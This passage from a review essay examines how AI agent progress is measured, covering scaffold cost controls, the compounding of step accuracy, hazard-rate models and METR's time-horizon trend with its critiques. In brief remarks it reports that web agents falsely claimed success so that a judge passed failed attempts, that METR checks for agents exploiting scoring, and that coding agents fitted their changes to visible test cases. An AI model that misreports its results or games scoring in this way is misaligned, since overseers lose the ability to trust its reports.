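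Kim and colleagues also scored each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1, based on how much its steps depend on each other and how difficult it is. Finance-Agent, which had the largest gains, scored 0.407, and PlanCraft, which had the largest losses, scored 0.419. For this kind of change, at least, the effect on performance depends much more on whether a task splits into independent parts than on how complex it is.

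Teams tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, although the best team on WorkBench was an exception. Some of the smaller differences are weak evidence because the tests on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified used only 20 tasks each. With eight models and one attempt per task, the 2% gain on Terminal-Bench amounts to about one extra success in 160 attempts.

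The paper contrasts these results with standard benchmarks, where it says adding agents steadily improves performance, reaching 89% on HumanEval with five agents. It suggests that agents answering an isolated question can outvote each other's errors, whereas errors in a long task spread into later steps. This is plausible, but the HumanEval figure comes from earlier work, and Kim and colleagues did not rerun it under their fixed budget. Their independent teams also didn't vote, so the two results differ in method as well as task.

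### What controls do to apparent gains

An agent that gets five tries will usually beat a model that gets one, even if nothing else about it is better. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, checked how much of the reported progress on HumanEval came from this. They reran three elaborate coding agents: LDB, which debugs its programs, LATS, which searches through alternative solutions, and Reflexion, which writes comments on its failures before trying again. Against these they set some very simple procedures:

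- **Retry** runs the same model up to five times, stopping when the program passes the example tests in the exercise.
- **Warming** does the same but makes the model's output a little more random each time.
- **Escalation** starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

Over five runs per agent, warming was not significantly less accurate than the best elaborate agent. LDB and Reflexion cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. The apparent gain from planning and reflection therefore disappears when the comparison includes an agent that just retries.

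Elaborate scaffolds may still be useful on other tasks. Retrying works well on HumanEval because the agent can stop once its code passes the example tests, and Kapoor and colleagues leave open whether planning and reflection help on harder programming tasks such as those in SWE-bench. But the result affects comparisons between the two kinds of test. If researchers subtract the effect of extra attempts on HumanEval but not on an agentic benchmark, the agentic gain will look larger than it should.

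Controlling for cost can also reveal progress that accuracy scores don't show. In an experiment on retrieving the right HotpotQA documents, Kapoor and colleagues chose the prompt's examples for both accuracy and brevity. This cut the running cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B, while accuracy stayed about the same as with the standard optimizers. The saving would matter to a user running millions of queries.

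*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compares an optimized scaffold with the original over many attempts per task. It also tests a reference system that keeps the original scaffold but uses a larger model or more reasoning. The tasks include plain text classification, so the design can be used beyond agentic benchmarks.

The largest controlled comparison is by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They ran agents 21,730 times, with nine models on nine agentic benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service, at a total cost of about $40,000. In 36 comparisons they changed only how much reasoning a model did. More reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. (The abstract describes this as reasoning "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is too strong, since the 21 include ties.)

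The same change can therefore help on one agentic benchmark and have no effect or hurt performance on another. Results are still uneven with later models. *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests 23 agents on designing software specifications, found that higher effort did not improve every model. But Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 0.274 to 0.447 out of 1 between the high and maximum effort settings, at about ten times the cost.

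Changing the scaffold has large effects too. An earlier version of the leaderboard paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), lists results for Claude Sonnet 4 on 300 live web tasks with two scaffolds. Browser-Use scored 40.0% and cost $1,577, and SeeAct scored 36.7% and cost $246. A developer who reported only accuracy could present the switch from SeeAct to Browser-Use as a gain of 3.3 points, even though it costs more than six times as much.

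Specialized scaffolds have a similar trade-off. Kapoor and colleagues compared them with a general-purpose scaffold on two of the benchmarks, one for reproducing scientific papers and one for fixing bugs. The specialized scaffolds did better in 20 of 24 comparisons but usually cost more. The researchers also had to discard every result from one scaffold for airline customer service, because its prompt contained tasks from the benchmark. They found the leak by reading the trajectories after paying for the runs.

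Another control is to keep the agents the same and change the test. By early 2025, the developers of OpenAI's Operator and of the open-source Browser Use had each reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on 15 websites. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, gave six web agents 300 new tasks on 136 live sites and had people judge every attempt. Operator succeeded on 61% and Browser Use on 30%. SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, scored 30.7%, slightly higher than three of the later agents.

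Many of the WebVoyager tasks were too easy. A crude agent that typed a query into Google and opened one of the results solved 51% of a sample of them, but only 22% of a sample of the new tasks. WebVoyager's LLM judge had also passed many failed attempts because the agents falsely claimed success in their closing messages. Xue and colleagues made the retest stricter by telling the agents not to use Google Search, so the fall from 90% is not only due to correcting inflated scores. Still, WebVoyager scores had not shown most of the difference between good and mediocre agents, even though the benchmark is agentic and its tasks look realistic.

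Testing on unseen cases is perhaps the hardest control to pass. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that improved scaffolds may overfit to a benchmark's tools and conventions. *AgentSWE* (2026) measured something similar by asking coding agents to improve other agents and testing the results on hidden cases. No coding agent closed more than 5% of the remaining gap to the target on average, and they often fitted their changes to the visible cases.

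### The cases side by side

| Study | What changed | Agentic benchmarks | Standard benchmarks | Larger gain on agentic tasks? | Steadier on agentic tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | written playbook | +5.9 to +17.0 points | +9.5 to +12.8 points | in points, with 1 of 3 models | across models, no; without answer keys, yes |
| *Meta-Harness* | automatically designed scaffold | +2.1 or +7.8 points | +4.7 points | depends on the rival | unclear |
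| *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* | agent edits its own code | separate experiments | little gain | unclear | unclear |
| Patel and colleagues | training on own attempts | +31% tasks, +24% capabilities | none | no comparison | another round lost ground |
| *Socratic-SWE* | training with skills from own trajectories | +4.5 to +7.8 points | none | no comparison | gains on all four |
| Kim and colleagues | teams instead of one agent | −70% to +81% | cited, not run | no comparison | no |
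| Kapoor and colleagues, HumanEval | elaborate scaffold instead of retries | none | no significant gain | no comparison | no comparison |
| Kapoor and colleagues, leaderboard | more reasoning | no gain in 21 of 36 cases | none | no comparison | no |
| *SLR-Eval* | more reasoning | gains for some models | none | no comparison | no |
| Xue and colleagues | new tasks and human judges | from about 90% to 61% and 30% | none | no comparison | no |
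| *AgentSWE* | coding agents improve other agents | at most 5% of the gap closed | none | no comparison | unclear |

Only the top two rows compare gains on both kinds of test, and the results in both are inconsistent. Gains are larger on agentic tasks for some models and some measures. The claim that gains are steadier on agentic tasks has less support, except for learning without an answer key.

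More studies of the same design would not fully settle the question, because AppWorld and FiNER differ in subject, tools, feedback, scoring rule and starting score, and any of these could explain a difference between their gains. Matching the starting scores would help, but a score of 40% can mean that an agent nearly solves most tasks, or that it solves the easy ones and is far from solving the rest. The same improvement would produce a large gain in the first case and almost none in the second.

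Isolating the effect of the scoring rule requires scoring the same attempts in more than one way. Patel and colleagues did this almost incidentally. Their best version had a larger relative gain in completed tasks than in capabilities (31% against 24%), but a larger percentage-point gain in capabilities (3.7 against 2.2). Another version, which they trained only on invented tasks, completed 8 fewer tasks than the original model but demonstrated 2 more capabilities, so whether it had improved depended on which score was used.

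## Why a small gain per step can be a large gain per task

Standard benchmarks score each short answer separately, whereas agentic benchmarks usually give credit only for a completed task. This difference alone can make the same improvement look small on a standard benchmark and large on an agentic one. A simple probability model explains why, although real agents depart from it in several ways.

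### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and the agent can't repair a mistake. Its chance S of completing the task is

$$S = p^n$$

Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for n gives the length of task that the agent completes at that rate:

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that gets 98% of steps right completes 36% of 50-step tasks, and one that gets 99% right completes 61%. The task length at which the agent succeeds half the time doubles, from about 34 steps to 69. A test of single steps would show a gain of one percentage point.

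A very small improvement in the step score $p$ raises the task score $p^n$ by about $n p^{n-1}$ times as much, because $n p^{n-1}$ is the derivative of $p^n$. The task score therefore rises by more than the step score when $n p^{n-1}$ is greater than 1. For 50 steps, this requires $p$ to be above about 0.92. The table gives this threshold for several task lengths, and the effect of raising the step score from 98% to 99%.

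| Steps | Threshold for p | Success at 98% per step | Success at 99% per step | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 96.0% | 98.0% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 81.7% | 90.4% | 8.7 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 36.4% | 60.5% | 24.1 |
| 200 | 0.974 | 1.8% | 13.4% | 11.6 |
| 500 | 0.988 | 0.004% | 0.7% | 0.7 |

On a 500-step task, the gain in task success is smaller than the one-point gain in accuracy per step. A very hard task also hides progress, because both agents fail nearly every time.

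When errors are rare, halving the error rate per step raises a task's success rate from S to roughly √S. The gain is largest when the success rate rises from 25% to 50%. More generally, cutting the error rate by a fraction f raises the success rate from S to about $S^{1-f}$, whatever the number of steps.

This fits the results of *Socratic-SWE* fairly well. A uniform 18% cut in the error rate would have produced gains of 7.1, 7.3, 6.4 and 5.2 points on its four benchmarks, and the trained agent actually gained 7.8, 7.0, 5.6 and 4.5. The agent may have improved about equally on all four, even though the gains in points, relative gains and gaps closed all differ.

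The size of the gain also depends on the measure. Going from 98% to 99% per step closes half the gap to a perfect step score, but only 38% of the gap on 50-step tasks and under 1% on 500-step tasks. Under this model, the share of the gap closed on a whole task can't exceed the share closed on a single step, because the task score rises fastest as the step score nears 100%. Compounding therefore doesn't explain the best evidence from Zhou and colleagues, where a larger share of the gap was closed on complex tasks. Their graders also gave partial credit for writing and games, so the formula applies only loosely to those tasks.

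### Long tasks with the plan supplied

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. It then measures how long models can keep carrying out a simple procedure.

Long tasks normally require knowledge, planning and execution, so a failure could come from any of the three. Sinha and colleagues isolated execution by giving each model the knowledge and the plan. The knowledge was a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The plan was the words they sent, one per turn, and the model had to look up each word's number and add it to a running total.

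In one experiment, seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters were told to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns, which implies an average accuracy of at most 95.5% per step. A model with a constant 99% per step would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, and a test of the first step would have missed most of that difference.

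To find out why accuracy fell as the task went on, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the model made. Some of the decline occurred even when the history had no errors, which suggests that a long context is itself a problem. Three models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

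By contrast, when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training on task success had made these models less inclined to continue a pattern, or that omitting their earlier reasoning from the conversation helped.

Reasoning also let models do much more in a single turn. Without it, none of four large models could reliably add more than six numbers at once. Among the reasoning models of 2025, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

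Adding numbers is unlike most real work, where several plans may be correct and an agent can often undo its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated failures from more realistic benchmarks and estimated that agents showed a similar pattern, building on or repeating their own errors, in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These estimates depend on judgments about what counts as the same pattern, so they are much weaker evidence than the experiment.

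### The formula against web tasks

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu et al., 2023) reports scores for both single steps and whole tasks, so its results allow a direct check of $p^n$. The models it tested are long outdated, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

The dataset has 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, and a task takes 7.3 actions on average. At every step, the model chooses an element of the page and an operation, such as clicking it or typing a city name into it. Operation F1 compares the words of the chosen operation with those of the correct one. A step succeeds if both the element and the operation are right, and a task succeeds if every step does. The table covers new tasks on websites that also appear in the training data.

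| Model | Operation F1 | Step success | Task success predicted by $p^{7.3}$ | Observed task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 base | 76.8 | 41.0% | 0.15% | 4.0% |
| Flan-T5 large | 75.7 | 50.3% | 0.7% | 7.1% |
| Flan-T5 XL | 75.7 | 52.0% | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6 | 17.4% | 0.0003% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 (50 tasks) | 60.6 | 36.2% | 0.06% | 2.0% |

From the smallest Flan-T5 to the largest, operation F1 fell by 1.1 points while step success rose by 11 points. A developer who looked only at F1 would have concluded that the largest model was slightly worse. This supports Zhou and colleagues' complaint about F1, but the problem is what Deng and colleagues applied it to. Operation F1 doesn't cover the choice of element, and accuracy on that choice rose from 43.6% to 55.1%.

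The task score did not magnify the improvement either, with a gain of only 1.2 points. For 7.3 steps the threshold is a step success of about 73%, and all these models were well below it. (The differences in task success are also noisy. With 252 tasks, the 5.2% and 7.1% correspond to 13 and 18 successes.)

Observed task success is far higher than the formula predicts, about six times higher for Flan-T5 XL. The excess must come from differences between tasks. It can't come from the model recovering from mistakes, because Deng and colleagues gave it the correct earlier actions at each step, so mistakes could neither spread nor be undone.

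Length is one such difference. If half the tasks took 3 steps and half took 11.6, the average would still be 7.3, but a model with 52% step success would complete 14% of the short tasks and about 7% of all tasks. Some tasks also have easier steps than others, and a model that gets most steps right on the easy tasks completes more tasks than its average step success suggests.

Grading can have a similar effect. *ScribeAgent* (2024) reports that Mind2Web's grading marks some choices as wrong even though they do the same thing as the correct one. The grading also penalizes clicking on a text field before typing in it, as ScribeAgent's agent did. Counting that click as an error would lower step success and cause whole tasks that contain a text field to fail, without affecting other tasks.

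### Half-lives

Human working time can take the place of the number of steps. METR, a research organization, measures agents by their time horizon, the length of task in human time at which an agent has an estimated 50% chance of success. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing, or hazard, for each minute a human would need. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

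$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, which serves as the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's.

The constant-hazard model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon, or about 3 times shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons.

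Human success also decays more slowly than the model predicts. People succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and still on more than 20% of the 12-hour ones. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would leave only 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, which comes from halving the success rate at each doubling of length instead of squaring it.)

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard after a reanalysis of METR's data. The new curve has an extra parameter, k:

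$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here λ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans. Agents therefore do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. METR's curve fits slightly better still, and the two curves give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time. Ord considers those horizons deeply uncertain.

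However, the hazard measured across many tasks can fall even if it stays constant on each one. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error per step on half its tasks and 10% on the other half. Its overall error rate on the first step is 5.5%. After 10 steps, most of the attempts without an error are on the easier tasks, and the error rate among all remaining attempts is 3.5%. After 50 steps it is 1.1%, a fifth of the initial rate. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

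Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any curve like METR's that declines gently enough could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards, or even from tasks that each have a rising hazard. Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the information needed to tell these possibilities apart. In the main reanalyses of METR's runs, Zhao found no sign of a falling hazard, and for several of the strongest models found signs of a rising one.

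That reading holds only if the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short task. Zhao tested this with chains of small calculations and found that the early steps were harder in the longer task. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it went on to step 48. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, doubling the task from 48 steps to 96 lowered accuracy on the first 48 by 31.5 points. In both cases p depended on n. These tasks were not agentic, though, so the size of the effect in real agent work is unknown.

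In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine older models on four kinds of synthetic task. A curve of the form $p^n$ described success better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. On the one task that required tool use, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with 2 or 4 links, 87% of the time with 8, and 13% with 16. Under the formula, doubling the links from 8 to 16 should square the success rate, giving 76%, so the decline was much steeper than predicted. The scores appear to come from 15 attempts each, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large. Across long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third.

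Differences between tasks make agents succeed on more long tasks than $p^n$ predicts from average step accuracy, while deterioration within a run makes them succeed on fewer. These effects partly cancel, which can make a curve look like $p^n$.

### Recovery

Agents can also repair their mistakes, which the formula ignores. If an agent repairs a fraction r of its errors before they do damage, each step ends well with probability

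$$p' = 1 - (1-p)(1-r)$$

With p = 0.98 and r = 0.5, this gives 0.99. An agent that learned to repair half its errors would therefore go from completing 36% of 50-step tasks to completing 61%, even if it made errors just as often. Tests such as Mind2Web can't measure this kind of progress because they supply the correct history at each step.

Recovery seems to have improved. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports, from a reading of failed runs, that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions. But r need not stay constant either. In the SWE-agent experiments, an edit was much less likely to eventually succeed after one failed attempt. Part of that drop may be because those edits were harder, and part may be due to the effect Sinha and colleagues observed from errors in the history.

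The evidence is mixed on whether clearing old material out of the context helps. Sinha and colleagues found that it helped with the running total, where the latest answer contained everything the model needed. When Mittal shortened the context and passed along a summary of the current state, success declined faster. Clearing out an agent's past errors may also remove information it needs.

### Smooth progress that looks sudden

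The same mathematics is behind a dispute about how language models improve. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On this definition, nobody could predict the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the choice of metric creates many of these jumps. For example, if successively larger models get 50%, 70%, 90% and 99% of digits right on addition problems with five-digit answers, and errors are independent, their exact-match scores are 3%, 17%, 59% and 95%. The ability seems to appear suddenly, although the models were improving all along. When Schaeffer and colleagues used metrics that gave credit for partly correct answers, they found that addition improved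 gradually and predictably, as Quanta Magazine describes.

Several replies argue that this does not explain every jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites a finding that some abilities appear when a model's error at predicting text falls below a threshold, whether or not the metric is continuous. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others.

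These replies are compatible with the original argument. All-or-nothing scoring alone can make steady progress look sudden, but some progress may be sudden anyway. Benchmark scores that stay near zero are poor evidence that agents aren't improving. An agent that goes from 90% to 95% success per step still completes only 8% of 50-step tasks, but at 99% it completes 61%.

### Whether the larger gain is real

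A larger gain on long tasks that comes from compounding can be real or an artefact of the scoring, depending on what the user needs. Nine correct digits of a ten-digit account number are useless, so scoring a payment system by digits would make it look much better than it is. When only a complete job has value, raising the completion rate from 36% to 61% is a real improvement. A user who can recognize failures and try again needs, on average, 1.7 attempts per finished job instead of 2.7.

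In other cases, incomplete work is still useful. If a person checks each step and corrects any errors, the better agent makes one error in every two 50-step tasks instead of one in each. This halves the corrections, which is a large benefit, but the success rate is the wrong way to measure it.

The same one-point improvement per step produces a gain per task of 2 points, 24 points or less than 1 point, depending only on the number of steps. A larger gain on complex tasks therefore doesn't show that the agent has improved more at complex work than at simple work. A researcher who wants to claim that a method suits complex tasks better has to show that it improved the steps of those tasks more, or that it improved planning or recovery.

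### Ceilings on short tests

Compounding has its greatest effect when step accuracy is already high, which is also where short tests stop being informative. Sinha and colleagues point out that steady doubling of the length of task a model can complete requires ever smaller gains per step:

| Length completed half the time | Step accuracy needed | Gain needed for this doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 84.1% | 13.4 points |
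| 8 steps | 91.7% | 7.6 points |
| 16 steps | 95.8% | 4.1 points |
| 32 steps | 97.9% | 2.1 points |
| 64 steps | 98.9% | 1.1 points |
| 128 steps | 99.5% | 0.5 points |

Small gains in step accuracy can look like stalled progress on a chart of short-test scores. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it can't measure further gains. On a test of 164 questions, the size of HumanEval, an agent with 99% step accuracy would make 1.6 errors on average and one with 99.9% would make 0.16, a difference too small to tell them apart. On 500-step tasks, the first succeeds 0.7% of the time and the second 61%. Mistakes in the answer key would hide even more, since a perfect agent would score only 98% on a test with 2% of its answers wrong.

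In the addition experiment, if errors were independent, GPT-5's 2,176 numbers would correspond to 99.99% accuracy per addition and Claude Sonnet 4's 432 to 99.95%. A test of single additions would need about 14,000 questions per model for that gap to reach two standard errors.

Newer models get near-perfect scores on harder checks than addition. In *ExeWorldBench*, Peng, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs that build working mechanical systems in 3D, such as a ramp that sends a ball into a row of dominoes. For systems with several stages, GPT-6 Astra's programs ran without crashing 99% of the time and Claude Fable 5.1's 100%, with each model working in its maker's coding tool. But the two models averaged only 5.25 and 4.08 out of 10 when a language model judged whether each stage worked and triggered the next.

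Averaged over all the models tested, these scores fell as the number of stages increased. The judge scored each stage separately and the benchmark averaged the results, so compounding in the scoring can't explain the decline. Either the stages were harder in longer systems, or failures in early stages spoiled later ones. GPT-6 Astra in its coding tool declined least, a result that could not have been seen from the share of programs that ran.

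## Trends across many models: time horizons and capability indices

If small gains per step add up over a long job, charting the length of jobs that agents can finish may show progress that doesn't show up in accuracy charts. METR's time horizon chart is the best-known example. It measures jobs in human working time, which isn't tied to any one benchmark, so it might also help compare gains on very different tests.

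### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has kept the main steps of the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. If three people needed 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the length is 60 minutes (an ordinary average would give 70).
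2. An agent attempts each task several times, about eight in the original paper and six now. A program scores each attempt, and METR converts any partial score to a pass or a fail. Human reviewers check attempts in which the agent may have exploited the scoring.
3. For each agent, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time.
4. The 50% horizon is where the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.
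5. METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs about 30 times faster takes 8 hours.

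The curve in step 3 is

$$p(t) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. Setting p to 80% gives a horizon of $h \cdot 2^{-1.39/\beta}$. A β of about 0.6 makes the 80% horizon a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, in line with METR's original results. With that value, the predictions for an agent with a two-hour horizon are:

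| Human time | 7.5 min | 24 min | 30 min | 2 h | 8 h | 32 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 92% | 80% | 77% | 50% | 23% | 8% |

A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

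*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across METR's data. If an agent's repeated attempts at a task were independent, they should all have the same result about 60% of the time, but they actually did 83% of the time. A 50% horizon therefore mostly measures how many tasks an agent can do, and only partly how reliably it does them.

### From seven months to under four

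METR first published the trend in March 2025, reporting that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes, a difference of nearly 11 doublings.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, including these five (in minutes):

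| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval, 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 | +11% |

The models ranked in the same order on both suites, but the size of the steps between them changed. On the original suite, the step from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 (a factor of 2.1) was larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5 (a factor of 1.5). In the results from the new suite a few weeks later, it was smaller (1.5 against 1.8).

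With the new tasks, METR's estimate of the long-run doubling time for time horizons barely changed, from 196 days to 197, although METR had to reuse the old estimates for models from before 2023. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

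Agents then began to saturate the new suite too. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take this estimate literally because the benchmark was nearly saturated. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it also warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

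Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The updated suite includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the frontier horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is around the top of Cotra's January range. However, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the precise figure deserves little weight.

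### The shortage of long tasks

The logistic curve shows why a nearly saturated suite gives such wide intervals. Solving it for the horizon gives

$$h = t \cdot 2^{\ln(p/(1-p))/\beta}$$

If β = 0.6 and, for simplicity, only 16-hour tasks matter, an agent that succeeds on 50% of them has a horizon of 16 hours, and one that succeeds on 60% has a horizon of 26 hours. Raising the success rate from 80% to 90% raises the horizon from 79 hours to 203. Ten percentage points are about three of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, so at the top of the range, succeeding on three more tasks can multiply an agent's horizon by 2.6.

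METR had also timed people on only 5 of those 31 tasks and estimated the times for the rest. The human times for the longest tasks, which matter most for current models, are therefore the least well measured.

The original suite had a similar weakness at shorter task lengths. Progress in 2025 was between horizons of one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in that range. With 14 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 13 percentage points. An error of that size would change a horizon by a factor of about 1.9 if these tasks alone determined it. The actual effect is somewhat smaller, because METR also fits its curve to shorter and longer tasks.

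METR is more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon because all the agents attempt the same tasks. If the sampled tasks happen to be easy, every horizon comes out too long, but the slope of the trend changes much less. This defence works best when the horizons being compared depend on the same tasks. GPT-4's horizon depends mainly on tasks of a few minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's on tasks of many hours, so an unlucky sample of long tasks would bend the recent end of the trend, from which people usually extrapolate.

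Other critics object to the narrow range of subjects. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share the chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, but METR's own page doesn't support this reading. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, have clear instructions, and need no knowledge of a particular workplace. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Its newer tasks that need judgment are harder for agents. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) also finds far shorter horizons in data from inside OpenAI and Google.

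### Checks on the statistics

METR's curve depends on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian examined this assumption using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the pattern of successes and failures, and related that difficulty to the logarithm of human time using a flexible curve instead of a straight line.

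The curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI, a 30-minute task in this suite is barely harder than a 2-minute one. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To check that the flexible curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian left out groups of related tasks, fitted the model to the others and predicted the missing results. Two versions of their model beat a METR-style baseline on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the methods give nearly the same results, so the finding changes the earlier part of the trend more than the recent part. Extending the suite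 also calls for caution, because difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond the current tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability as a single number without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. It therefore seems that METR's chart shows ability on these tasks well, but that its axis in minutes and hours is partly misleading.

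A second reanalysis concerns the human times themselves. METR treats them as exact, but people differ, some tasks had only a few successful attempts, and METR discards failed ones. In the original longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, carried these uncertainties through to the results:

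| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | intervals for horizons widen by 14% |
| Take failed human attempts into account | horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people | horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |
| Any of the variations tested | doubling time moves by less than 10% |

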